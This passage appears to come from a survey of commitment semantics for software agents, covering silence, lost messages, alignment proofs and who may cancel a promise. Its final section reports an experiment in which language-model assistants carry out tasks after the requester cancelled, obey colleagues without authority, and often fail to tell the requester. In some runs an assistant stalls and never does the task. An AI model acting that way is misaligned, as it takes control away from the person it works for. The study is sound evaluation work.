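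Letia and Groza, in *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments*, translate parts of contract law into rules for software agents, and are stricter about silence than the *Restatement*. In their model, a promise begins as an "open offer", which its debtor may cancel without penalty, and becomes binding only when the other party does something to accept it. If the carrier promises to deliver once the buyer pays, for example, the buyer accepts by paying and giving notice of the payment. A buyer that wants the carrier to promise first can set a deadline, and the request fails if the carrier hasn't promised by then. Late acceptance becomes a counter-offer, so if the buyer paid on Thursday when the deadline was Wednesday, the carrier could choose whether to take the deal.

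Letia and Groza's treatment of free promises comes closer to binding a silent agent. Suppose the carrier promises on Monday to deliver the crate for free. On Tuesday the buyer informs the carrier that it has relied on this and promised the crate to a client. That notice makes the carrier's promise binding, although the carrier has sent nothing since Monday. If the carrier then fails to deliver, it owes damages for the buyer's reliance. The rule adapts promissory estoppel, a legal doctrine that stops people from withdrawing promises that others have foreseeably relied on. It gives a carrier that has made a loose promise a reason to cancel it quickly, but it doesn't bind a carrier that has promised nothing.

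### Binding a stranger by writing to it

If silence counted as consent for everyone, anyone could bind an agent by writing to it. The thousand buyers could then commit a carrier to deliveries, whereas under a duty to answer they could only burden it with replies. A carrier with one truck might be unable to meet even two Friday requests that it had overlooked. DC takes such a rule so far that even a question puts a statement in the other player's commitment store.

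Prior agreement is the best answer, because it supplies the consent that a stranger's message lacks. It can also limit when silence counts as consent. For example, the carrier's contract might cover only this buyer, crates below a certain weight, and at most three requests a week. Strangers' messages would then not commit the carrier to anything, however many arrived, and the buyer could not overload it with commitments.

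Authority can take the place of agreement, as it does for Verdicchio and Colombetti's orders, but a stranger may claim authority it doesn't have. Singh's semantics offers some protection because, in the version in his text, every requester is committed towards the group to the claim that the receiver has agreed to accept its requests. If no such agreement exists, the claim is false, and the group can establish this without examining anyone's intentions. The sender is then at fault, and the carrier owes nothing.

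Low stakes limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't justify imposing the commitment, and a thousand one-euro commitments still cost a thousand euros. A designer could make silence create a smaller commitment than delivery, such as holding a place on the truck for an hour. This would help the buyer a little while it looked elsewhere, but strangers could still fill the truck with reservations.

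An easy way to object protects only an agent that has received the message and can answer, so it doesn't help a carrier that has crashed. The objection must also take a form that works, as Chris's useless denial in DC shows. The easiest objection would be a standing notice, sent once to the marketplace, that the carrier's silence never means yes, but any carrier that planned to use silence strategically would send that notice as soon as it joined.

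Prior agreement has the same weakness, since a carrier that values the freedom to keep silent can decline to sign. Treating silence as consent therefore deters strategic silence only if carriers have a reason to give up that freedom. A marketplace could make the rule a condition of entry, or buyers could offer more work or better prices to carriers that accept it.

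## Whether the parties can tell deliberate silence from a lost or late message

If every carrier in a marketplace has agreed that its silence until noon means yes, the buyer and the carrier still have to agree on whether the carrier was silent. The same applies to a time-out that ends a request and to a duty to answer by a deadline. Each rule takes effect if no answer came in time, and each party can check that only against its own record of messages sent and received.

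### One answer in two records

Suppose the buyer promises on Monday to pay if the carrier agrees by noon on Tuesday. By agreeing, the carrier commits itself to delivering once it has the money. The buyer's commitment is C₁ and the carrier's is C₂:

C₁ = C(buyer, carrier, carrier agrees by Tuesday noon, 100 euros paid by Wednesday)

C₂ = C(carrier, buyer, 100 euros paid by Wednesday, crate delivered by Friday)

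The carrier sends its agree message at 11:59, and the network takes two minutes to deliver it.

| Time on Tuesday | Carrier's record | Buyer's record |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | Agree sent. C₁ is detached, so the buyer owes 100 euros, and C₂ is conditional | No answer yet. C₁ is conditional and C₂ is null |
| 12:00 | No change | C₁ expires |
| 12:01 | No change | Agree arrives, a minute late |
| 12:05 | The carrier is keeping a truck free for Friday | The buyer hires another carrier |

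Neither program has made a mistake, but the carrier now expects 100 euros that nobody owes according to the buyer's record. C₂ expires if the money hasn't arrived by the end of Wednesday, but the carrier may have turned down other loads by then.

Extra messages make it less likely that the parties will disagree about whether they have a deal, but can't rule it out. Suppose the buyer confirms every agree message, and the carrier considers the deal closed only once it receives the confirmation. If the network loses the confirmation, the buyer thinks there is a deal and the carrier doesn't. Adding a confirmation of the confirmation leaves the same problem, because that message can also be lost.

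Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, a name Jim Gray gave it in 1978. The proof that it has no solution is by contradiction. If some exchange always brought both parties to the same decision, even though the network may lose any message, there would be a shortest such exchange. The sender of its last message can't know whether the message arrived, so the sender must decide the same way in either case. The receiver has to match that decision, so it can't depend on the last message either. A shorter exchange without that message would therefore also work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

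In *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2020) assume only that every message the network delivers was sent by someone. An agent that hasn't received a message therefore can't tell whether the message was lost, is late or was never sent.

### What alignment requires

Alignment, as Chopra and Singh defined it in 2009, demands less than identical records. Whenever the creditor infers from its messages that a commitment is in force, the debtor must infer it too. For debtor x and creditor y:

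C(x, y, r, u) ∈ S(y) ⇒ C(x, y, r, u) ∈ S(x)

Here S(x) is the set of statements that follow from the messages x has sent and received. The condition applies in only one direction. Chopra and Singh hold that no harm is done if the debtor infers a commitment and the creditor doesn't.

By this definition, the parties in the crate example are misaligned on C₁ but aligned on C₂. The carrier is the creditor of C₁ and infers a debt that the buyer doesn't. The carrier is the debtor of C₂, so the parties count as aligned even though only the carrier infers the commitment and is needlessly keeping a truck free. Misalignment therefore covers a creditor's expectation that the debtor doesn't share, but not a debtor's wasted preparation.

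In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a bookseller, Bookie, offers Alice a book for $12, sees no reply and repeats the offer. Alice has meanwhile sent a rejection, which crosses the repeated offer. Bookie sees the rejection last and concludes that there is no offer, while Alice sees the repeated offer last and concludes that there is one. A program that asks again whenever its timer runs out can cause the same confusion.

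Their solution lets agents send any message at any time but changes what the messages do:

- A create message adds a commitment to an agent's record only if the record shows no earlier creation of that commitment or a stronger one, and the consequent isn't already true.
- A release message, from the creditor, removes the commitment and all weaker ones, unless a strictly stronger one is in force. It also marks them as already created, so a create message that arrives later has no effect.
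- A cancel message has the same effects as a release but comes from the debtor.

One commitment is stronger than another if it requires no more of the creditor and binds the debtor to at least as much. For example, a promise to carry two crates for 100 euros is stronger than a promise to carry one of them for the same price.

Under these rules, Alice's rejection is a release. When the repeated offer reaches her, her record already shows that Bookie made it, so the repeat has no effect and both conclude that there is no offer. But Bookie then can't revive a rejected offer just by sending it again. He has to mark it as new, for instance by attaching a fresh number to the payment and the book.

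In addition, a creditor that learns the antecedent is true must tell the debtor, and a debtor that learns the consequent is true must tell the creditor. Both usually have good reason to do so, because the creditor wants the debtor to perform and the debtor wants the creditor to know that it has performed.

Another rule can require an agent to act against its own interest. If a carrier's cancellation and the buyer's payment cross in transit, the protocol must already specify which takes priority. If payment takes priority, the carrier has to send a new create message for the commitment it just tried to cancel. Otherwise, the buyer has to release the carrier from that commitment despite having paid.

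Chopra and Singh prove that any system of agents that follows these rules is aligned whenever no message is in transit and every agent has sent the messages it is required to send. The proof assumes that the network delivers every message and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. The rules do not require an acknowledgement before a commitment changes, because Chopra and Singh think a debtor should not need its creditor's approval to cancel or discharge a commitment.

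The model has no clock. An agent observes only messages, so it can't notice that noon has passed unless its environment sends it a message about the time. The buyer accepts the statement "The carrier agreed by Tuesday noon" as true when a message asserting it arrives. If the carrier's agree message included that statement, the buyer would accept it at 12:01 and owe 100 euros. This restores alignment, but only because the buyer trusts the carrier's claim about the time. A carrier that decided at three o'clock could make the same claim. Chopra and Singh leave cheating aside as a separate question of trust.

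Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, drop the assumption that messages arrive in order. They also stop relying on moments when nothing is in transit, which a busy system may never reach. Each commitment now belongs to a numbered transaction. A cancel or release message permanently removes the whole transaction, so a create message for it that arrives later has no effect. They prove that the agents always progress towards alignment, provided every message eventually arrives and every agent sends the notifications it owes.

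The 2015 version also removes the priority rule, but only by making cancellation always take precedence. If the carrier cancels just as the buyer pays, both parties' records will show no commitment to deliver. The parties are then aligned, but the buyer has paid 100 euros for nothing unless another rule provides a refund.

### How Cupid represents a missing event

Neither version of alignment covers a deadline that passes without a message, but *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) does. In the Cupid language, a designer defines a commitment by the events that create, detach and discharge it. An agent stores events with their times in a database, which it queries to work out the state of each commitment.

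If the buyer sends its request at noon on Monday and the system counts in minutes, C₁ could look like this:

```
commitment Pay buyer to carrier
create Request
detach Agree [, Request + 1440]
discharge Payment [, Request + 3600]
```

The agree message must come less than 1,440 minutes after the request, so one that comes at exactly noon on Tuesday is late. The payment must come before the end of Wednesday.

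Cupid expresses absence with an operator, ⊖, which can be read as "except". X ⊖ Y selects each occurrence of X that has no matching Y. With c for the creating event, r for the detaching event and u for the discharging event, the two kinds of failure are:

expired = c ⊖ r

violated = (c ⊓ r) ⊖ u

The symbol ⊓ means that both events have occurred. The buyer's program finds expired offers by searching for requests with no matching agree message within the time allowed. Each agree message includes an identifier that shows which request the message answers.

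Cupid also dates a missing event to the moment its window closed, so that it's clear when the offer expired. The missing agree message is therefore dated Tuesday noon, and a query at 11:30 doesn't yet report the offer as expired. Expiry counts as an event like any other, so it can trigger a further commitment. For example, a marketplace could charge a carrier 5 euros for leaving a request unanswered.

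A badly chosen deadline can keep a commitment from ever expiring. Suppose a carrier's bid stands until three hours after the buyer acknowledges it. If the buyer never acknowledges it, the bid never expires. Chopra and Singh avoid this by requiring deadlines in the detach clause to be finite and to count only from the commitment's creation. Deadlines in the discharge clause may also count from the commitment's detachment. They prove that a commitment written this way can't remain open forever, so an agent can't keep it open by withholding a message.

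But each agent queries its own database. The buyer's database records the agree message at 12:01, so the query returns C₁ as expired. The carrier's database records it at 11:59, so there C₁ is detached. Chopra and Singh contrast their approach with an earlier system by Montali and colleagues, in which one "institutional" agent tracks everyone's commitments. That agent would have a single time for the message, but both parties would have to rely on its record.

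### Tosca and the problem of the last few minutes

*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) combines Cupid's deadlines with alignment. It builds on information protocols, which specify what an agent must know before sending each message and what new information the message creates. In a purchase, for example, a quote creates an order number and a price. A payment must include that order number, so the customer can pay only after seeing the quote. The protocol does not otherwise restrict the sequence of messages.

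Tosca takes an information protocol and a set of commitments, and automatically adds the messages that the parties need to stay aligned. In one example, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money, instead of the merchant. The customer infers that the merchant must now ship the goods, but the merchant hasn't seen the payment. Tosca adds a message that lets the customer tell the merchant about it. In general, the creditor must be able to tell the debtor that a commitment exists, is detached or is violated, and the debtor must be able to tell the creditor that it is discharged or expired.

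King and colleagues prove that, whatever has happened so far, the exchange can continue in a way that brings the parties into alignment. The agents still have to choose to continue that way, because Tosca doesn't force them to forward messages. King and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on how far the agents forward them.

For deadlines, King and colleagues also assume that when both parties learn of a message, any difference in when they learn of it doesn't lead them to different conclusions. This excludes the crate example, where one party dates the message before noon and the other dates it after noon. To justify the assumption, they cite earlier advice to make time limits about ten times longer than the largest delay and clock error.

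That works well for agents that reply at random times. If the largest delay is five minutes and the buyer allows a day, only about one reply in 290 would be sent on time but might arrive late. But a carrier hoping for a better-paid load has a reason to wait until the last minute, so its replies will cluster in the few minutes when the two records can differ, however long the time limit is.

### Reminders

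Another approach is to have the agents handle lost messages themselves instead of assuming that the network delivers every one. *Bungie* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2020) treats a fault as an unmet expectation. In its example, a patient reports symptoms to a doctor, who sends a prescription to a pharmacist, who supplies the medicine. After sending the report, the patient's program sets a timer for the expected medicine, for instance for two business days. If the timer runs out, the program sends the report again. A doctor who receives a duplicate takes it as a sign that something went missing and resends the prescription. The duplicate can't start a second case, because it has the same visit number as the original.

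An agent can notice that a message is lost only if it was expecting one. The pharmacist doesn't expect a prescription until one arrives, so only the patient can start the recovery. Similarly, a carrier that never received Monday's request has no reason to ask for it, so the buyer has to send it again.

*Mandrake* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2022) tested this approach on 1,000 simulated patient reports, in settings where one or more agents lost 1%, 5% or 25% of their messages. Without reminders, the system completed fewer cases as losses accumulated. If every agent loses a quarter of its messages, all three messages in a case should get through only about 42% of the time. Reminders let the system recover from the losses in every setting. A second policy, in which the doctor also sent the patient a copy of the prescription, worked as well, and needed fewer messages from the patient when only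 the doctor's connection was unreliable.

*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) explains that a seller that hasn't received a payment can't tell whether the network delayed it or the buyer never sent it. TCP, the internet's standard method for reliable delivery, can resend a lost message but can't help if the buyer never sent one. The example policy in the paper's software reminds the buyer once a day, up to five times.

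Reminders make message loss a less likely explanation for silence, though they can't show what an agent intends. Suppose the crate's buyer sends its request six times and a willing carrier answers every copy it receives. If the network independently loses a quarter of the messages in each direction, all six attempts fail about 0.7% of the time. With 1% losses, the chance is below one in ten billion. But a broken connection can block all six at once, so the buyer should spread them out and use more than one route. A crashed carrier would also leave all six unanswered.

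### Acceptance when sent or when received

Contract law also has to handle cases where two parties' records differ, and it has rules for which party bears the risk. In the English case *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), wool sellers posted an offer but misaddressed the letter. The buyers posted an acceptance as soon as the offer reached them. The sellers had not heard back when they expected to, and they sold the wool to someone else the day before the acceptance arrived. The court held that the buyers had a contract.

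The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* sets out a similar rule for American law. Unless the offer provides otherwise, an acceptance sent by a suitable medium takes effect once it leaves the sender's possession, even if it never arrives. Under the Vienna sales convention, an acceptance instead takes effect when it reaches the party that made the offer. English courts also require receipt for near-instant media such as telex.

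If acceptance counts when sent, the carrier's message sent at 11:59 creates a deal, and the buyer that hired someone else at 12:05 has one more truck than it needs. If acceptance counts when received, there is no deal, and the carrier has kept a truck free unnecessarily. For software agents, the simplest solution is to write "agree sent by noon" or "agree received by noon" in the offer.

Whether the deadline applies to sending or to receipt, one party controls the evidence. Under a sending rule, the evidence is the carrier's log, so a carrier could wait until three o'clock, find no better load, and claim that it had accepted at 11:59 but the network delayed or lost the message. Under a receipt rule, the evidence is the buyer's log, so a buyer that has found a cheaper carrier could claim that the acceptance arrived too late.

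The Vienna convention makes an exception to its receipt rule for a late written acceptance. If the document shows that it would have arrived in time under normal conditions, the acceptance counts unless the other side objects without delay. Under a similar rule for the crate, the buyer would have to reply at 12:01 that its offer had lapsed, or its silence would make the deal binding. This would protect an honest carrier from a slow network, but the buyer would still need reliable evidence of when the carrier sent its message.

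### The claim that the request never came

A carrier can also read Monday's request, stay silent, and later claim that it never arrived. If silence merely ends the request, the carrier gains little from this lie, because it owes nothing anyway. If the carrier has a duty to answer, the lie could save it the 5-euro charge for breaking that duty. If silence counts as consent, the lie could free it from the delivery itself, because the framework contract requires that the carrier received the request.

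The alignment proofs don't help the buyer answer a claim that a message never arrived. They assume that the network delivers every message, so the claim could never be true in those models, but it could be in a real marketplace. Loss statistics don't help much either. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) defines a message-loss rate as the share of sent messages that fail to reach the recipient. If the measurement relies on recipients' reports, every false denial of receipt raises the measured rate and makes the next denial more believable.

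Three remedies would give the buyer evidence:

| Remedy | What it proves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A signed receipt from the carrier | The carrier's program received this request | The carrier's cooperation, and a signature that others can check |
| A shared log on which the buyer posts the request | The request was available to the carrier from a certain time | An agreement that posting counts as delivery, and a log that neither party can alter |
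| A trusted third party that delivers the request | The request reached the carrier's registered address at a certain time | A service that both sides trust, that stays online and that doesn't collude with either |

A receipt refutes the claim, but a carrier that plans to stay silent can also withhold the receipt. Automatic acknowledgements are harder to withhold selectively, because the program sends them before anyone has decided how to respond, but they also prove less. Christie and colleagues point out that an acknowledgement from the network shows only that data arrived, whereas one from the agent shows that the agent observed the message. An unsigned acknowledgement of either kind may satisfy the buyer but not a marketplace, since the buyer could have invented it.

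The shared log and the third party work without the carrier's cooperation on the day, provided it agreed to them beforehand, and the marketplace can make that agreement a condition of joining. Both also give each message a single time, which would settle the dispute over 11:59 and 12:01. King and colleagues observe that shared memory makes alignment trivial, but their work is for agents that have none. The carrier then has to keep checking the log or the registered address, and it bears the risk if its own connection fails.

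Even when delivery is proven, the carrier's program may have crashed before it could answer. A marketplace-wide log can help here too, for example by showing that the carrier answered another buyer at 11:40, so its program was running twenty minutes before the deadline. The carrier could still say that it needed more time to check its trucks, and no record of messages can disprove that.

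## Who may cancel or release a commitment, and what their silence does

Suppose the carrier answers in time and agrees on Tuesday morning to deliver the crate. Either party may still want to end the deal before Friday, because the carrier finds the better-paid load it had hoped for or the buyer no longer needs the crate moved. If the carrier can withdraw alone, it doesn't have to wait for an answer, but if it needs the buyer's consent, it stays bound while the buyer is silent.

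### Who holds which power

In Singh's ontology, the debtor can cancel a commitment, and the creditor or the group can release it. He considers commitments generally revocable, and thinks the terms for revoking one matter as much as the terms for satisfying it. An earlier version of his scheme gave every commitment a cancellation clause, a condition that had to hold before the debtor could cancel. The clause "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and the clause "true" let the debtor cancel at will. A clause could also link two commitments, so that the carrier could cancel its promise to deliver the crate only after cancelling its promise to insure it. Singh later moved these conditions into policies. A policy that is a norm of the group is itself a metacommitment, so a carrier that ignores it when cancelling breaks a second commitment.

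Fornara and Colombetti write that the creditor, not the debtor, may cancel an existing commitment, but their methods for cancelling work only on precommitments and conditional commitments. Once the buyer has paid, nobody can end the carrier's commitment early. If the buyer no longer needed the crate on Thursday, it could not release the carrier, and the carrier would be in violation if it did not deliver.

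*Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith) lets the debtor cancel at any time, but treats a cancellation after payment as a violation. A carrier that has suspended the job must reactivate the commitment before cancelling. *Resolving Commitments among Autonomous Agents* (Mallya, Yolum and Singh, 2003) keeps Singh's division of powers, but its definition of breach is more lenient toward cancellation.

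| Model | The carrier's power to withdraw | The buyer's power to let the carrier off | Result if the carrier withdraws after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | May cancel, within the group's policies | May release, as may the group | Depends on the policies |
| Fornara and Colombetti | None once it has accepted | Before payment only | The model has no such move, and a missed delivery is a violation |
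| Telang and colleagues | May cancel | May release before or after payment | Violation |
| Mallya and colleagues | May cancel | May release until a breach | No breach, if delivery was still possible |
| Letia and Groza | May cancel freely while its promise is an open offer | May release once the promise is binding | The carrier owes damages |

### Cancelling first to avoid a breach

Mallya and colleagues' definition of breach uses three moments in time. In simplified notation, a commitment c counts as breached at moment m if there are moments m₁ ≤ m₃ ≤ m such that:

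- create(c) holds at m₁
- AG ¬discharge(c) holds at m₃
- active(c) holds from m₁ to m₃

AG means "always, in every possible future", so at m₃ the debtor can no longer fulfil the commitment. A commitment is active until someone cancels, releases, delegates, assigns or discharges it. These commitments have no antecedent, so the definition fits the carrier's position after Wednesday, when the buyer has paid and the carrier owes a delivery unconditionally.

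Suppose the carrier cancels at noon on Thursday, while it could still deliver on time, and no crate arrives by the end of Friday. The commitment stopped being active before delivery became impossible, so the last condition is not met and there is no breach. A debtor can therefore avoid a breach by cancelling while it can still perform. In Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith's lifecycle, the same cancellation would itself have put the carrier in violation.

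The carrier must cancel while it can still deliver the crate on time, so its last chance to cancel may come well before the deadline. If it sends its only truck abroad on Thursday morning and nobody else can bring the crate in time, it breaches the commitment then, and a cancellation at noon is too late. But the buyer would need to know where the truck was to establish this, and the messages may not show it.

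A breach is permanent, and Mallya and colleagues also rule out every later operation on a breached commitment, so the carrier cannot cancel it on Saturday and the buyer cannot release it. A buyer that wanted to forgive a late delivery would instead have to waive whatever penalty followed.

According to the same paper, cancellation is generally "compensated by making another commitment", which would limit this escape. On Thursday, for instance, the carrier might commit to refunding the 100 euros by Monday. But the formal model requires a replacement commitment only when an agent delegates or assigns a commitment, not when an agent cancels one. Even if the carrier did promise a refund, it could cancel that promise on Sunday and again avoid a breach.

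A designer could close this gap by having the carrier commit to the refund when it agrees to the delivery:

C(carrier, buyer, 100 euros paid ∧ carrier cancels the delivery, 100 euros refunded within two days)

Under Singh's scheme, a policy could make this commitment irrevocable. A cancellation on Thursday would then trigger the refund without a further promise from the carrier. The buyer would get its money back but would still need another truck, so the designer might add a fee for backing out.

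Under Letia and Groza's rules, breach of a binding promise normally creates a new commitment to pay damages. The earlier the debtor gives notice by cancelling, the less it owes. Breach usually also ends the original commitment, because common-law courts prefer awarding money to forcing performance, but the rules allow an order for "specific performance" to keep the commitment in force.

### The carrier drops the job without a word

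Suppose the carrier gives up on the delivery on Thursday morning and tells nobody. The record shows the commitment as detached until the end of Friday, when it becomes violated. The buyer loses a day in which it could have looked for another truck.

Whether the carrier benefits from speaking depends on the model. In Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith's lifecycle, a message on Thursday only brings the violation forward, whereas silence lets the carrier change its mind and still deliver. Under Mallya and colleagues' definition, the message prevents a breach that silence would cause, but the carrier has no reason to send it promptly, since a message on Friday afternoon works equally well if the carrier could still deliver. Letia and Groza's falling damages reward early notice, which the buyer needs.

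If the carrier gives up before payment, its silence can do more harm. On Wednesday morning it could still cancel without violating anything. If it stays silent, the buyer may pay that afternoon for a delivery the carrier no longer plans to make. A carrier that wants to avoid trouble will cancel, but one that wants to hold on to the 100 euros for a while has a reason to stay silent.

Telang and colleagues offer rules of good practice for a debtor whose goal of performing has failed or ended. If the commitment is detached, the debtor either takes up the goal again (the "persist" rule) or cancels the commitment (the "give up" rule). Similarly, a buyer that abandons its plan to pay should release the carrier instead of leaving it to wait for the money. The aim is what they call a coherent state, in which an agent's goals match its commitments. A carrier that has dropped its goal but still owes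 the delivery is not in a coherent state. However, agents may choose whether to follow these rules, and the buyer can't see the carrier's goals.

Work on joint action by Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes takes a stricter approach. As Singh describes it, the participants may drop a joint commitment only once they mutually believe that it is off, meaning that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Dropping a job without telling the others would then be a fault in itself. But agents cannot reach mutual belief over an unreliable network, for the same reason that the two generals' problem has no solution.

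A duty to report a change of mind is also hard to enforce, because nobody outside the carrier can tell when it gave up. The contract could instead require the carrier to confirm by noon on Thursday that it has assigned a truck. If the confirmation didn't arrive, the buyer could act while it still had time to find another carrier.

Outside help may come too late without such a checkpoint. *Combining Practical and Dialectical Commitments for Service Engagements*, by Telang, Kalia and colleagues, includes an escalation pattern in which a customer reports a violation to a higher authority, which has another supplier take over. Because the pattern starts with a violation, a carrier that keeps quiet until Friday night also delays the replacement.

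### The buyer ignores a request for release

In another version of Thursday, the carrier asks the buyer to release it and offers to return the 100 euros. The buyer doesn't reply.

Under a time-out, the carrier's request lapses and the carrier must still deliver. Under Flores and Kremer's policies, the buyer has a duty to answer, but the carrier remains bound until the buyer accepts the request. Both rules therefore leave things as they were before the request. This protected the carrier when it was silent on Tuesday, because it had promised nothing yet, but on Thursday it protects a silent buyer. The buyer can look for a cheaper truck while keeping this one in reserve, then grant the release on Friday morning if it finds one.

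Singh observes that a creditor that doesn't want a commitment can easily release the debtor if the policies allow it. This works among agents that cooperate, but in a market the buyer may gain by waiting. In Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith's lifecycle, the carrier can cancel anyway and accept the violation. In Singh's scheme it can also turn to the group, which may release a debtor itself and may even commit to doing so under set conditions. A marketplace could promise:

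C(marketplace, carrier, release requested by Thursday noon ∧ refund paid ∧ no answer by six o'clock, marketplace releases carrier)

The buyer's silence would then count as consent. The buyer would have to send a refusal to keep its claim, so it could not silently hold the carrier in reserve. Like any rule that counts silence as consent, this one requires the buyer's prior agreement and proof that the request arrived. Even then, a buyer whose program crashed at noon would lose a delivery it had paid for.

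Under Letia and Groza's rules, a buyer that accepts an offer by paying must also give notice of the payment. If the buyer pays on Wednesday but never tells the carrier, the carrier may cancel without breach, provided it returns the money. A buyer that has paid only 40 euros but has given notice is better protected, because part performance removes the carrier's power to cancel.

### The buyer never confirms the delivery

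Suppose the crate arrives on Friday morning. Under Flores and Kremer's fourth policy, the carrier proposes that the two sides discharge the commitment, and the buyer says nothing.

Without an acceptance, the commitment to deliver stays on the record even though the crate is in the buyer's warehouse. That could hurt the carrier if a marketplace limited the number of open commitments per carrier, or if an escrow service held the carrier's payment until the buyer confirmed.

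Singh avoids the problem by requiring an objective test of discharge. The carrier discharges its commitment by delivering the crate, whatever the buyer says. However, the promised condition may refer to another agent's view. Singh contrasts a commitment to make the sky green with a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. In the same way, "crate delivered by Friday" differs from "buyer confirms by Friday that the crate arrived". If the carrier accepts the second wording, the buyer can put the carrier in violation by staying silent.

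Even with the first wording, somebody has to establish that the crate arrived. Telang, Kalia and colleagues deal with such questions through dialectical commitments, in which the debtor commits to a claim being true instead of promising to make it true. One of their patterns covers a supplier that claims to have done its work properly. Applied to the crate, it gives:

D(carrier, buyer, crate delivered, buyer agrees ∨ authority agrees)

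If the buyer disagrees with the carrier's claim, the pattern lets the carrier establish it through the authority. A silent buyer hasn't disagreed, so a designer should also let the carrier go to the authority once a deadline has passed. If the authority finds that the crate never arrived, the carrier should withdraw the claim. Telang and colleagues record whether a claim is true separately from whether the debtor still asserts it, so the record would show both that the claim was false and that the carrier had retracted it.

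A simpler solution is to treat two days of silence after a delivery notice as confirmation. A buyer that had received nothing could object within that time, and a signed delivery slip or photograph would help settle the dispute.

### An experiment on who may release an agent's promise

All these rules assume that an agent checks who is speaking before it removes a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do so when they act as an assistant in a team's chat channel. In one scenario, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Later, somebody tells it not to. The speaker may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot.

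In other episodes, a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, claims that the task is impossible, or tells the assistant to go ahead after Alice has cancelled. In some episodes nobody cancels. After one or twenty more steps of office chat, the assistant receives an automatic notice that the condition holds, and the researchers record whether it acts.

The design combines 15 such situations with two versions of the workplace policy, two delays, eight tasks and three wordings, which makes 1,440 scripted episodes. Wei and colleagues used two of the tasks to tune their prompts and report results on the other 1,080 episodes. One version of the policy has no rule about cancelling. The other has an explicit rule that only the requester, or someone the requester has named, may cancel a request, and that a manager does not automatically have that power.

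The assistant can make two opposite errors. In an unauthorized release, it drops the promise on the word of someone who has no power to release it, without asking the requester. In an override, it carries out the promise after someone with that power has released it. The study needed to measure both because an assistant could avoid the first error by never dropping a promise, or the second by dropping every one. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without a stated policy, then with one.

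| Model | Promise dropped though nobody cancelled | Override | Unauthorized release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 / 6 | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 / 28 | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 |

A manager's cancellation counts as an unauthorized release only where the policy was stated, because without a stated policy there is no single right answer about what a manager may do.

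Llama dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61% rate of unauthorized release probably reflects forgetting more than obedience. The first column is inflated by one badly designed task, which asked the assistant to post an announcement but left out the text. Several models asked for the text, but the scripted reply confirmed only that the requester still wanted the post. All of gpt-6.1-sol's drops in that column came from this task. With the task excluded and no stated policy, Llama's rate is still 57% and Qwen3.8-27B's is 20%.

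Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly erred by overriding cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge a cancellation and then, a few turns later, do the task anyway when the condition came true. When no policy was stated, it still acted in 69% of runs after the requester cancelled directly. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol rarely overrode a cancellation but accepted one from almost anyone. Without a policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, after an ordinary colleague directly told them to. Stating the policy largely corrected their acceptance of unauthorized cancellations, but it did little to reduce overriding in the smaller models, and gpt-6-luna overrode cancellations more often with it.

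Most models also obeyed a colleague who told them to go ahead after the requester had cancelled. Without a policy, five of the six did so in 67% to 100% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

When a colleague named by the requester cancelled, assistants without a policy told the requester in at most 19% of runs. With a policy, the rate ranged from 16% for Qwen3.5-9B to 88% for gpt-6.1-sol. These figures are probably too high, because the model that judged the messages counted some notices that a human annotator did not. A requester who hears nothing may keep expecting a room that the assistant no longer plans to book, which is the kind of misalignment that Chopra and Singh's rules should prevent.

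Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger to record each promise, the person they owed it to and its current status. They left out gpt-6.1-sol, which had made no overrides. Without a stated policy, the ledger cut the override rate from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma, and from 21% to zero for gpt-6-luna. Llama's rate fell less, from 32% to 24%.

But when someone without the power to release a commitment tried to cancel it, the models also recorded a release in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those entries. Unauthorized release rose from 11% to 55% for Gemma and from 9% to 67% for Qwen3.5-9B, after subtracting the promises that each model dropped anyway. Combining the ledger with the policy worked better. All five models handled a larger share of episodes correctly than with the policy alone, though the gain was clear only for gpt-6-luna, which went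 from 49% to 83%.

The status entry matters as much as the creditor's name. In a separate test, the researchers showed the models a note that correctly named the creditor but did not record any release. The override rate then rose for three models, from 53% to 74% for Gemma, because the note still listed cancelled promises as open. When they added the correct status, Gemma's rate fell to 32%. Fornara and Colombetti's commitment objects have a state field to record this status.

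The fixed scripts limit what the experiment can show about the crate. Every cancellation arrives before the condition comes true, so the study covers only conditional commitments, not a carrier that wants to withdraw after payment. The assistant gains nothing by breaking a promise, so its failures are not evidence of strategic silence. The requester also answers the assistant's first question at once and truthfully, so no episode shows how long an assistant would wait for a creditor that didn't reply, or what it would do when it stopped waiting.

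However, only the requester ever answers messages, which created some unintended silences. When a colleague falsely claimed that a task was impossible, gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B often checked the claim, confirmed with the requester, and then also asked the colleague or the manager. When no reply came, they held off on the task. In half of gpt-6.1-sol's runs with a false claim and no stated policy, it checked the claim but never did the task. Wei and colleagues count these runs as dropped promises, but point out that in a real workplace the colleague would have answered.

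## What an agent gains by staying silent

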